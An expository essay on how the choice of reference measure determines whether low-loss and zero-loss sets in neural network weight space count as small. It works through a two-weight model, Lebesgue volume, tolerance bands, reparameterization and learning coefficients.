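# How the choice of reference measure decides whether low-loss sets in weight space are small

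## What it means to call a training target small

A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers, called weights. A setting of all n weights is a point in an n-dimensional space, called weight space, and each point determines one function from inputs to outputs. Training is a search for a point with low training loss, a score that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples and is zero when every output is exactly right. The usual search method, gradient descent, starts at a random point and repeatedly takes a short step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

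The zero-loss set is the set of weight settings at which the training loss is exactly zero. Training usually stops slightly short of it, so a more practical target is the tolerance band, the set of weight settings whose loss is at most a chosen tolerance ε. The size of these sets bears on how much of training's success is due to the search method. If one weight setting in ten fits the examples, ten or so random draws will probably find a solution, and gradient descent has contributed almost nothing. If one in 2^1000 fits, random drawing is hopeless, and the success of gradient descent needs explaining.

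"One in ten" is a proportion, but weight space has infinitely many points, so a tenth of it has no meaning until we decide how much of the space lies in each region. Several reasonable ways of deciding this give different answers.

### Measures, null sets and bits

A measure assigns nonnegative sizes to sets, and when a set splits into separate pieces, the sizes of the pieces add up to the size of the whole. Length, area and volume are measures, and Lebesgue measure extends them to any finite number of dimensions. Counting a set's members is also a measure, and so is a probability distribution, which gives the whole space size 1. The reference measure is whichever measure someone uses to judge whether a target is large or small.

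A null set is a set of measure zero. It need not be empty. For example, a single point on a line has length zero, and a straight line in a plane has area zero. Whether a set is null depends on the measure. The same straight line has positive length, and under counting measure only the empty set is null. Zero-loss sets are often null under Lebesgue measure, which is one reason to work with tolerance bands.

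Since the interesting proportions are tiny, it is convenient to state them in bits. For a target T inside a space Ω, with reference measure μ,

B = −log₂( μ(T) / μ(Ω) ).

A target that fills half the space is 1 bit small, one that fills a quarter is 2 bits small, and one that fills a millionth is about 20 bits small. Each further bit halves the target, and a null target is infinitely many bits small. The formula works only if the whole space has finite size.

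The LessWrong essay *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes Bertrand's paradox, in which the choice of measure changes a probability. Draw an equilateral triangle inscribed in a circle, then draw a random chord of the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random on the circumference, 1/2 if one picks a random radius and a random point on it and draws the chord through that point at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the disk. All three calculations are correct, so the set of long chords is 1.58 bits, 1 bit or 2 bits small, depending on the measure. The essay concludes that "random" has no meaning until one knows something about the sampling process.

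The disagreement is at most one bit for chords, but it can be much larger in weight space. Suppose we measure the same target as a fraction of two boxes that both contain it, one twice as wide as the other in every direction. Each weight adds one bit to the difference between the two results, so with a billion weights they differ by a billion bits.

### Two accounts of optimization that rest on size

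Much of the interest in target size comes from attempts to define optimization. Alex Flint proposed calling something an optimizing system if it tends to evolve from anywhere in a broad basin of attraction towards a small set of target configurations, even when disturbed on the way. A simple example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites its estimate mid-run with another positive number that is not too large, the next steps will bring the estimate back to about 1.414. Billiard balls on a table have no such tendency, since nudging one changes where they come to rest.

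Without a condition on the target's size, everything would be an optimizing system. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022), a progress report signed by Ramana, Abram, Josiah and Daniel, gives the example of a rock that just sits there. The rock "reaches" its target from every starting point, but it does not qualify as an optimizing system because the target is no smaller than the space of all its configurations.

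Training fits the pattern if we treat the weights as the system, though Flint prefers to describe the whole physical computer. The target is the tolerance band, and the basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which gradient descent reaches it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, had earlier put a number on a related idea. One starts from a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, looks at the outcome that a process in fact reached, and counts all the outcomes that rank at least as high. If there are infinitely many, one integrates over them, which is to say that one adds up their measure. Then one divides by the size of the whole space and takes the logarithm:

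optimization power of x = −log₂( μ(outcomes at least as good as x) / μ(all outcomes) ).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023), a later LessWrong post, gives a small example. If there are eight possible outcomes and a process achieves the second best, two of the eight are at least that good. The proportion is one in four, so the process has exerted 2 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky chose logarithms because realistic proportions are far smaller. For example, someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need many more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

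The natural way to rank weight settings in training is by loss, lowest first. If a run ends at loss ε, the tolerance band is the set of weight settings with loss at most ε, which are those at least as good as the one the run reached. Yudkowsky's optimization power, applied to a training run, is therefore how small this band is, measured in bits. Only the order of the losses matters, so taking the square root of both the loss and the tolerance leaves the band unchanged.

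Flint compares the target with its basin, while Yudkowsky compares it with the whole space, so a target could fill much of its basin and still be a tiny fraction of the space. Neither account measures the effort needed to reach the target. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that climbing a single hill seems to take less power than finding the highest of many peaks, even when the two summits are equally rare. Yudkowsky replied that he was only trying to integrate over a measure, not to describe the space relative to a particular search method. By this standard, a target can be thousands of bits small and still be easy for gradient descent to reach.

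### Where the measure is supposed to come from

Yudkowsky lists "a measure of the space of outcomes" among the things the calculation requires. If the space is finite, he suggests counting the outcomes. For other spaces, the essay refers to a prior measure that describes the probabilities without optimization, but the reader has to supply that measure.

Flint's definition sets no threshold for "small" and no way to measure size, so a target that leaves out a single state of the basin would count as smaller than the basin. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* notes that a dynamical system, meaning a set of states with a rule for moving between them, has in general no canonical notion of size. Ordinary n-dimensional space has some natural candidates, such as Euclidean distance, but other spaces may have none.

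Adam Gleave found a way to inflate a system's measured optimization power without changing what the system does. He adds dummy variables to its description, with a rule that resets them all to zero after each step. The system can now start from any combination of dummy values but always ends with all of them at zero, so the basin grows while the target stays the same size. A dummy variable with 1,024 possible values adds 10 bits and a hundred of them add 1,000, so any system can be made to measure as an arbitrarily powerful optimizer.

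Gleave considered choosing the space of configurations by Occam's razor, but suspected that the result would still depend on one's prior. The four researchers instead take the space to be the set of states that some observer considers possible, and no observer has a reason to include the dummies. That seems right, but it makes size depend on the observer. A narrower fix is to leave the zeros out of the target, since dummies add bits only if the target requires them to be zero. If states are ranked by loss, all values of a dummy that doesn't affect the loss count as equally good, so the target and the space grow by the same factor and the number of bits stays the same. This matters for neural networks because they can contain weights that don't affect the output. Such weights inflate the number of bits if the target is "wherever training ends up" and training pushes them to zero, but not if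 the target is the tolerance band and the reference measure treats them as independent of the other weights.

The same researchers point out that using entropy, the standard gauge of uncertainty, does not avoid the need for a measure in a continuous space. Differential entropy, the most direct extension of entropy to continuous quantities, can be negative and changes with the choice of coordinates. Relative entropy avoids these defects, but computing it requires choosing an underlying measure first. A single positive weight illustrates the problem with coordinates. On the ordinary scale, the interval from 10 to 100 is ten times as long as the interval from 1 to 10, but on a logarithmic scale they are equal.

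*Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes measuring a target's size by its probability under a default distribution, which describes one's beliefs about the outcome if nobody acts, or if the agent takes some default action. A score of 2 bits then means that the chance of doing this well anyway was one in four. This is better than counting outcomes in at least one respect. A commenter on the post imagines a list of outcomes in which the laws of physics continue to hold in one entry and break in a vast number of others. By counting, any process that leaves physics intact has hit an extremely small target. A sensible default distribution gives the other entries next to no probability, so leaving physics intact earns almost no bits.

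Another commenter objected that finding the default distribution is "the entire problem". A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, so the same taco should be worth more bits in the desert. But to write down the two default probabilities, one must already know what makes a taco easy or hard to get, which is close to what one hoped to learn from the measure. A second complaint is that success stops being surprising to anyone who understands the agent well enough, so optimization seems to disappear as knowledge grows. The four researchers reach the same puzzle by starting with the belief that a system is optimizing for a target. Anyone who believes this should think the target likely, and a likely target is a large one when measured by one's own probabilities.

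Yudkowsky's essay already answers this second complaint. The number measures how surprising the outcome would be if no optimization process were present, and learning about an optimizer does not change that. One participant in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the owner thinks the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, and the robot tidies it, then the robot has exerted 11 bits of optimization. The calculation uses only the owner's beliefs about what would happen without the robot, so the owner's certainty about the robot does not affect it. If a flatmate would have tidied up half the time anyway, the same robot exerts only 1 bit. Another participant objected that such baselines exist only in the mind. The reply was to run a controlled experiment in which the same messy room is prepared twice, with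 the robot put in only once, and the results are compared.

I think this answers the draining-away complaint better than it answers the taco case. From it we learn what the default distribution is about, but not which distribution it is. An outcome that would be surprising without an optimizer is also weaker evidence for one than it looks. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of an optimizer that would certainly achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome only 10 bits up the ranking had a probability of 1 in 1,024 by chance, yet it counts against that optimizer being present.

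In the draft *The optimization toolbox* (2023), Alex Altair tries to take the baseline from the system's own behavior, because some systems move up the ranking by default. Altair averages the bits that the system gains over a given time from a set of initial conditions, then subtracts this average from the gain of the trajectory in question. A training run would then score above zero only if it gained more bits than the average run. But the average depends on which starting points are included and how they are weighted, which in a continuous space is again a choice of measure.

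Training is easy to compare with a control, since anyone can initialize a network and leave it untrained. The initial weights are actually sampled from the initialization distribution, so there is more reason to use it as the default reference measure than there is for most distributions. That reason isn't decisive, because engineers choose the initialization distribution partly for how well training works from it, which means some of the selection has happened before the first training step.

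### A model with two weights

The disagreements are easiest to follow in a network small enough to draw. This one has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by b and then by a, so f(x) = a·b·x. The only training example has input 1 and target output 1. The squared-error loss is therefore (ab − 1)², which is zero when the slope ab equals 1.

Weight space is now a plane, with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical. The zero-loss set is the curve ab = 1, a hyperbola with two pieces. On one piece, both weights are positive. It falls steeply beside the vertical axis, passes through (½, 2), (1, 1) and (2, ½), and flattens out along the horizontal axis without touching it. The other piece is the reflection of the first through the origin, so both weights are negative.

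The tolerance band is the set of weights for which the slope is off by at most 0.01, so |ab − 1| ≤ 0.01, which corresponds to a squared loss of at most ε = 0.0001. It forms a thin strip around each piece of the curve. At a = 1 the strip runs from b = 0.99 to b = 1.01, a height of 0.02. At a = 100 the height is only 0.0002, but the strip extends forever along both axes.

Every point on the curve computes the same function, f(x) = x, because doubling a and halving b leaves their product unchanged. Large networks are redundant in this way too. In AXRP's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet explains that the map from a network's parameters to the model they produce is not one-to-one, and that one can always vary the parameters in some directions without changing the input-output behavior. So measuring the target's size among weight settings is different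 from measuring it among functions.

Researchers already use more than one measure. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, from the research group EleutherAI, offers a method for estimating the size of the region around a given network in which behavior stays similar, under either a Gaussian (bell-curve) or a uniform measure. A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* would rather consider every way to assign values to the weights in a fixed floating-point format, the format in which computers store such numbers. For the two-weight model, the candidates are these:

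- Lebesgue measure gives the area of the strip inside some chosen region, which one then divides by the area of the region.
- The initialization distribution gives the chance that a and b land in the strip when one draws them at random, for instance from two independent bell curves.
- A count at finite precision gives the number of pairs (a, b) in the strip that a computer can store, as a share of all the pairs that it can store.
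- A measure on functions leaves a and b aside and assigns a size to the interval of slopes from 0.99 to 1.01.
- Distance and random slices, which are not measures in the strict sense, give how far the strip lies from a starting point and how often a line placed at random runs into it.

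## What Lebesgue measure says about exact solutions and where plain volume fails

Lebesgue measure is the obvious first candidate because it needs only the coordinates of weight space. In the two-weight model, the zero-loss curve ab = 1 has zero area, while the tolerance band around it has infinite area. Both problems recur in large networks, for different reasons.

### Why exact solutions usually have volume zero

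For any fixed a, at most one value of b satisfies ab = 1, so every vertical line meets the curve ab = 1 in a set of length zero. Integrating these lengths over a shows that the curve has area zero.

The same slicing shows that a real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere vanishes only on a null set. A function is real-analytic if it equals a convergent power series near each point. Polynomials, exponentials and the hyperbolic tangent are real-analytic, and so are their sums, products and compositions. Along a single line, such a function either vanishes throughout or has isolated zeros, whose total length is zero. *The probability of entanglement* (2007) gives a short proof of this kind. It picks a direction in which some derivative is nonzero, so that the function can't vanish along a whole line, then slices space into lines in that direction and adds up the lengths of the zero sets.

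*The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) proves the theorem without integration. At each zero, some derivative must be nonzero, since otherwise the power series there would be zero, and so would the function. If the lowest order of a nonzero derivative is k, some derivative of order k − 1 is zero at the point but has a nonzero slope there. Near the point, the zeros of that derivative therefore form a smooth sheet with one dimension fewer than the space and no volume. A function has only countably many derivatives, and a countable union of null sets is null. The same argument shows that the zero set has dimension at most n − 1 in an n-dimensional space.

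To apply the theorem to training, we need the loss to be real-analytic in the weights. With squared error, it is if the network's output is, and that depends mainly on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers, the networks behind current language models, are real-analytic in their weights if their activation function is real-analytic, as the hyperbolic tangent and the popular GELU are. A single weight setting with positive loss then shows that the zero-loss set is null. In the two-weight model, a = b = 0 is such a setting.

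Nikolaou and colleagues studied a different null set, the weights at which two different prompts produce the same internal representation, and had to show that training doesn't move a network into it. A gradient descent step with a fixed step size is itself a real-analytic map, and outside a null set of starting points it can't map a set of positive volume to one of zero volume. If the initial weights are drawn from a distribution with a density, their distribution therefore still has a density after any finite number of steps, and they land in a given null set with probability zero.

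Their proof is for the cross-entropy loss, but the same argument applies to the two-weight model, where the factor by which a step changes small areas is a polynomial in a and b that is not identically zero. So in exact arithmetic, gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of landing on the curve ab = 1 after any fixed number of steps, although it can get arbitrarily close.

The dimension of the zero-loss set depends on the number of training examples. In *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2018) proved that for a network with n weights, one output, a smooth activation function and squared error, trained on d examples with d smaller than n, the zero-loss set is generically a smooth surface of dimension n − d. Each example requires the output to equal its target, which gives one equation, and each equation normally removes one dimension. For the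 two-weight model, the dimension is 2 − 1 = 1, so the set is a curve.

"Generically" means that one may first have to change the data by an arbitrarily small amount. If the target in the two-weight model were 0 instead of 1, the solutions of ab = 0 would be the two axes, which cross at the origin, so the set wouldn't be smooth there. Changing the target to 0.001 makes the set a smooth hyperbola.

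The theorem allows the surface to be empty, in which case no exact solution exists. Cooper shows that solutions exist if the last hidden layer has at least d units and a suitable activation function, and *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), which discusses the same theorem, suggests that they exist at much smaller widths. With several outputs, each example imposes one equation per output. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained a network with 269,722 weights to perfect accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images in ten classes. Fitting exact values for all ten outputs would impose 500,000 equations, and for generic targets no setting of the weights satisfies them all. The network can classify every training image correctly and still have no exact solution under squared error.

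### Losses that leave room for exact solutions

Classification error, also called 0–1 loss, is the share of examples that the network gets wrong. It jumps between values, so it is not real-analytic. If a network classifies every example correctly with some margin, it still does so when its weights change slightly, so the solutions fill an open region. Suppose the two-weight model labels its input positive whenever its output is positive, and that positive is the correct label. Then every setting with ab > 0 is an exact solution. These settings fill half of any square centered on the origin, so the target is 1 bit small there.

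Guess and check draws weights at random until a draw fits the training data, so it can finish only if the set of weights that fit has positive volume. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which guess and check reached zero training error on training sets of up to 32 examples.

The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·f), where f is the output and the label y is 1 or −1. It is zero when the network is right by a margin of at least 1. In the two-weight model with label 1, this happens wherever ab ≥ 1. These settings fill 46 percent of the square where both weights lie between −8 and 8, which corresponds to a size of 1.1 bits (−log₂ 0.46).

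*The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) gives a general description of the local minima of the hinge loss for networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. The kinks in the units and in the loss divide weight space into finitely many open cells, separated by boundaries of measure zero. A local minimum either lies in or on the edge of a cell where the loss is constant, or lies on a boundary away from all such cells and has positive loss. An exact solution has zero loss, so it must be of the first kind, and the constant loss on that cell is also zero because the loss is continuous. A ReLU network with at least one exact solution under the hinge loss therefore has an open region of them.

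Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, averages −log p over the examples, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. The loss is zero only if every p equals 1, and the standard formula for turning outputs into probabilities never gives exactly 1 at finite weights. The zero-loss set is therefore empty, although rounding in a computer can still produce a loss of exactly zero. Every measure assigns the empty set size zero, so only the tolerance band is left to measure.

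For ReLU networks with squared error, the set of exact solutions can have zero or positive volume. The loss is a polynomial on each of finitely many regions of weight space, and *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that a polynomial's zeros have measure zero unless the polynomial is zero everywhere. The exact solutions therefore have positive volume only if the loss is zero throughout one of these regions. This can happen when units are dead, meaning that they output zero on every training example.

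The function f(x) = a·max(0, b·x), with input 1 as before, outputs 0 whenever b is negative, whatever a is. That half of the plane would consist of exact solutions if the target were 0, but with a target of 1 it is a plateau where the loss is 1. *Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks, Part 2* (2020) reports such a plateau at loss 1 when a bias of −20 switched off every hidden unit. *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (2021) proves that in shallow ReLU networks with an affine (straight-line) target function, dead units are the only cause of local minima that are not global. So constant regions can take up a lot of weight space, but they are usually places where training gets stuck rather than exact solutions.

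### How much a null verdict tells us

If the zero-loss set has Lebesgue measure zero, it usually has measure zero under the initialization distribution too. Many measures have a density, a function whose integral over a set gives the size of the set. If the density is positive everywhere, as it is for a bell curve of any width, the measure has exactly the same measure-zero sets as Lebesgue measure. A measure can give the zero-loss set a positive size only if it concentrates on thin sets, for example by forcing two weights to be equal or allowing only the points of a grid.

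The agreement ends as soon as a target has positive size. Let P and Q be two distributions that draw each of n weights independently, and suppose that for a single weight the density of P is never more than c times that of Q. Multiplying over the weights gives, for any target T,

P(T) ≤ cⁿ · Q(T).

In bits, T is at most n·log₂ c smaller under Q than under P. For example, let P be a bell curve centered at zero and Q one that is twice as wide. The density of P is at most twice that of Q, and it is exactly twice at zero, so each weight can make a target close to the origin nearly one bit smaller under Q, much as doubling the width of a box does. But T can be smaller under P than under Q by any number of bits. At six standard deviations of P from zero, Q is about 365,000 times as dense, which makes a small target there over 18 bits per weight smaller under P.

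Very different sets can also have Lebesgue measure zero. If we require a = 1 and b = 1 instead of ab = 1, the target becomes a single point on the old curve, but Lebesgue measure still makes both sets infinitely many bits small. The same is true in n dimensions of a single point and a surface that lacks only one dimension. Codimension, the number of dimensions a set lacks, distinguishes the point from the curve because it is 2 for the point and 1 for the curve. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) uses a generalized version of codimension to describe loss landscapes. Allowing a tolerance also distinguishes the two sets, because the area around the point shrinks faster than the area around the curve as the tolerance decreases.

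Even the dimension of a solution set doesn't determine how far away the nearest solution is. The rational numbers have measure zero and dimension zero, yet there is one arbitrarily close to every point on the number line. Karhadkar and colleagues found a milder version of this in two-layer ReLU networks with one-dimensional inputs. They divide weight space into activation regions, in each of which the same units are active on the same examples. If the network is wide enough, all but a small fraction of the nonempty regions, counted without regard to size, contain exact solutions under squared error. In each of these regions, the solutions form a flat set whose codimension is the number of examples. The required width grows only slightly faster than the number of examples. A random starting point may well lie in a region with many exact solutions, though it will not be one itself.

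### Infinite area and the choice of a box

A tolerance band around the exact solutions has positive volume, but that volume can be infinite. In the two-weight model, the band has height 0.02/a at horizontal position a, so its area between a = 1 and a = 10 is 0.02·ln 10, or about 0.046. Each further tenfold increase in a adds the same area, so the total is infinite.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proves the same for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Multiplying the n₁ weights of the first layer by a positive number α and dividing the n₂ weights of the second layer by α leaves the function unchanged, because scaling a ReLU unit's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. But this rescaling multiplies volumes in weight space by α^(n₁ − n₂). If the layers differ in size, it can make the volume of a small cube of near-solutions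 around a minimum as large as one likes. If they are equal in size, as in the two-weight model, all the rescaled copies of the cube have the same volume, and one can choose infinitely many that don't overlap. Either way, the set of near-solutions has infinite volume. The theorem covers every minimum at which neither layer is entirely zero, so volume can't rank these minima.

Unused inputs, like symmetry, can make the volume infinite. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, the EleutherAI paper by Scherlis and Belrose, describes a small network for handwritten digits with several input pixels that the validation images never use. The weights attached to those pixels can take any value without affecting the network's behavior on these images. Weighting the space by a bell curve makes all such volumes finite, but the resulting measure is no longer Lebesgue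 measure.

The simplest remedy that stays with Lebesgue measure is to put a box around the origin and ask what fraction of it the band fills. Let the box run from −R to R in both directions, and write δ for the tolerance on the slope, here 0.01. In the quarter of the box where both weights are positive, the settings with ab ≤ c have area c·(1 + ln(R²/c)). Subtracting the value at c = 1 − δ from the value at c = 1 + δ leaves about 4δ·ln R. The strip's other piece has the same area, and the whole box has area 4R², so

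share of the box ≈ 2δ·ln R / R².

| R | Area of the strip inside the box | Share of the box | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 0.04 | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 8.1 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10.6 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.74 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 29.0 |

The first row shows the largest share possible for a box of this kind. A box with R = 0.99 misses the strip completely, so the same target has a share of zero and is infinitely many bits small. As R grows, the strip's area inside the box increases without limit, but its share of the box falls to zero.

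The size of the box also affects how two targets compare with each other, even though both are shares of the same area. Suppose a second band, |ab − 100| ≤ 0.01, has the same tolerance around a slope of 100. At R = 8 the box contains none of it, because the product of two weights can't exceed 64, so the original band is infinitely larger. At R = 100 the original band is twice as large as the new one, and as R grows further the ratio approaches 1.

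### What happens when the coordinates change

Stretching or rotating the axes multiplies all volumes by the same factor, which preserves their ratios, but a nonlinear change of coordinates can change those ratios. Dinh and colleagues point out that a suitable reparameterization of the same family of functions makes a chosen minimum flatter or sharper than the others without changing any function's predictions.

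If we restrict the two-weight model to positive weights and replace a and b by their logarithms, the condition ab = 1 becomes ln a + ln b = 0. The hyperbola becomes a straight line, and the band around it becomes a strip of constant width. The band around slope 100 becomes a parallel strip that is 100 times thinner, because an error of 0.01 is relatively much smaller at 100 than at 1. In a very large box, the two bands have nearly equal areas on the ordinary scale, but on the logarithmic scale their areas differ by a factor of about 100, a difference of 6.6 bits from two weights.

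Gradient descent takes its steps in the weights that the engineer wrote down, and it would follow a different path if the program stored their logarithms instead. This is a reason to measure volume in those coordinates rather than others, at least for questions about that training run. But fixing the coordinates doesn't solve the problem for flatness measured as curvature. Dinh and colleagues show that curvature can vary without limit among weight settings that compute the same function. In the two-weight model, the second derivative of the loss in its steepest direction is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although both points compute the same function.

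### Volumes measured around trained networks

Researchers have measured volumes despite these objections, and some of the differences they found are very large. Huang and colleagues asked why training finds solutions that generalize, meaning they also work on new data, when bad solutions exist nearby. To produce bad solutions, they "poisoned" the loss by adding a term that rewards wrong answers on a second set of examples. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, ordinary and poisoned training both reached 100 percent accuracy on the training set, but on test images the ordinary network scored 97.1 percent and the poisoned one 28.2 percent.

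They then measured the low-loss region around each minimum. From the trained weights, they moved in a random direction until the loss exceeded 0.1, recorded the distance r, and repeated this for 3,000 directions. The volume in n dimensions is

V = ωₙ · (average of rⁿ over directions),

where ωₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. For SVHN, the regions around good minima were larger by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude, which is about 33,000 bits. A number like that does not need a dramatic difference in shape. In a network with 270,000 weights, a radius 9 percent longer in every direction is enough.

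Huang and colleagues concluded that an optimizer almost never finds the bad minima because their basins are so small. The experiment supports this for the bad minima that poisoning produces. But it measures individual regions and doesn't show how many there are of each kind. Huang and colleagues ended by asking how to define volume correctly in a space where rescaling leaves the network unchanged.

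Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, used the same method to study training on correct data. They trained networks on datasets of different sizes, then measured the low-loss region around each network in the loss landscape of a small dataset, where they all have low loss. Most runs used 500 random directions and a loss cutoff of 0.1. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, networks trained on 60 images had larger regions in the 60-image landscape than networks trained on all 60,000. Yet a network trained on 60 images classified only 67.5 percent of the test set correctly, compared with 97.7 percent for one trained on all 60,000. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

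So the network that generalizes best does not have the largest region. The result still fits the idea that training tends to find large regions, since with 60 images it finds large, poor solutions rather than small, good ones. Adding data shrinks the regions of poor solutions faster than those of good ones, until the good solutions have the largest regions left. Poisoned networks again had smaller regions, in most cases even when only about 3 percent of the training set was mislabeled.

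The pattern failed on two tasks, a toy problem with spiral-shaped classes and arithmetic modulo 97. Training on a large dataset sometimes found a smaller region than training on an even larger one, though the differences were no bigger than those between random seeds. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many such small regions with a large total volume. That is possible, but measuring one region at a time can't test it. Pakman and colleagues note that their version of the volume hypothesis is instead about the fraction of the set with zero training error that generalizes well. Even a perfect measurement around one network would not give that fraction.

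The measurements are rough because the formula raises r to the power n, so the longest direction decides the result. With about 235,000 weights, the size of the main MNIST network, a direction 1 percent longer than the others counts for 10^1,016 times as much. Scherlis and Belrose showed that the plain method's estimate is, with high probability, millions of orders of magnitude too low. Fan and colleagues accept that their absolute volumes rise with the number of sampled directions, and rely only on comparisons between networks of the same architecture. Those comparisons held up with 50 directions instead of 500.

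The method also measures only the star-shaped part of the band, meaning the points that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without leaving the band, so it returns a finite answer for an infinite region. Fan and colleagues derived an exact formula for the star-shaped area in the two-weight model. With a tolerance of 0.01, it gives about 0.0078, compared with 0.17 for the whole strip in the box with R = 8. The area is the same whichever point on the curve it is measured from, even though the curvature varies, but they could not tell whether this extends to larger networks.

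The scaling argument of Dinh and colleagues shows that plain volume can change when the network's function does not. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by α > 0 and dividing the next by α leaves the function unchanged. This rescaling maps straight lines to straight lines, so it carries one star-shaped region onto another. It multiplies the region's volume by α^(n₁ − n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers, so the volume stays the same only if the layers have equally many weights. With the layer sizes of the MNIST model, doubling the first layer and halving the second would multiply the volume by about 10^50,000.

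To limit this effect, Fan and colleagues scale each random perturbation by the norm (length) of the weights it acts on. This is another choice of measure, which in effect expresses the size of each region in units of the network's own weights. For networks measured in the loss landscape of their own training data, they report that the longest radius shrinks as a power of the number of examples. On MNIST, the exponent is −0.18 with this scaling, so ten times as much data reduces the volume by about 43,000 orders of magnitude. Without the scaling, the exponent is −0.086 and the reduction is about 20,000 orders. With the scaling and a loss cutoff of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the reduction is about 62,000 orders.

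## How the size of a near-solution set depends on the tolerance

The tolerance of 0.01 in the two-weight model was arbitrary. Every tolerance band shrinks as the tolerance is lowered, but some shrink much faster than others. Let V(ε) be the volume of the band with tolerance ε inside a fixed, bounded region of weight space. For real-analytic losses, V(ε) falls roughly as a power of ε, and the power depends on the shape of the solution set.

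### Bowls and smooth surfaces

Suppose first that the solution is a single point at the bottom of a quadratic bowl. In suitably rotated coordinates centered on that point, the loss is ½(h₁x₁² + … + hₙxₙ²), where each h is a positive curvature. The points with loss at most ε fill an ellipsoid whose half-width in direction i is √(2ε/hᵢ). Multiplying the half-widths together gives

V(ε) = ωₙ · (2ε)^(n/2) / √(h₁h₂···hₙ),

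where ωₙ is again the volume of a ball of radius 1. A sharper bowl has a smaller constant, but the exponent is n/2 for every bowl. For example, if the target is a = 1 and b = 1, with loss (a − 1)² + (b − 1)², the band is a disk of area πε and the exponent is 1.

Now suppose the solutions form a surface defined by k constraints, and the loss is g₁² + … + g_k², where each g is zero when its constraint holds. If the gradients of the constraints are linearly independent, we can use the k values of g as coordinates near the surface, along with n − k coordinates that run along it. The tolerance restricts only the first k, which must lie in a ball of radius √ε and volume ω_k·ε^(k/2). The other coordinates contribute a factor that doesn't depend on ε, so V(ε) ∝ ε^(k/2). *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an introductory post, does this calculation for a flat surface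 and interprets the exponent as half the number of weights that are not free.

In the two-weight model with target slope 1, k is 1. The tolerance on the slope is √ε, and the strip's area in the box where both weights lie between −R and R is about 8·ln R·√ε, so the exponent of ε is 1/2.

The number of constraints can be far below the number of weights. A linear network that multiplies its input by ten 100 × 100 matrices has 100,000 weights, but the matrix it computes has only 10,000 entries. If the target matrix is invertible, the exponent is 5,000, compared with 50,000 for a bowl in the same space. By Cooper's theorem, a large nonlinear network with one output normally has one constraint per training example. With 50,000 examples, the exponent is then 25,000, whether the network has a million weights or a billion.

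### Where solution sets cross

If the target slope is 0, the solutions of ab = 0 are the two axes, which cross at the origin. The gradient of ab is zero there, so the argument for smooth surfaces fails. But the area is easy to calculate directly. Take the quarter of the square [−1, 1]² where both weights are positive, and let δ be the tolerance on the slope. If a is below δ, every b up to 1 satisfies ab ≤ δ, which gives an area of δ. For larger a, b can go up to δ/a, and integrating from a = δ to a = 1 adds δ·ln(1/δ). The other quarters are the same, so

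share of the square with |ab| ≤ δ = δ(1 + ln(1/δ)).

At δ = 0.01 the share is 5.6 percent, or 4.2 bits. Substituting δ = √ε gives the share in terms of the loss as √ε·(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). The exponent of ε is still 1/2, but the crossing adds a logarithmic factor.

The statistician Sumio Watanabe showed that this pattern is general. For a nonnegative real-analytic loss on a bounded region that contains solutions,

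V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1) as ε → 0.

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number, and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. A bowl has λ = n/2 and m = 1, a smooth surface has λ = k/2 and m = 1, and the cross has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. λ is at most n/2 if the region has a solution in its interior. The exponent can be larger when the solutions lie only on the region's boundary. For example, the curve ab = 1 touches the square [−1, 1]² only at two corners, where the band has an area of about ε, so the exponent is 1 instead of 1/2.

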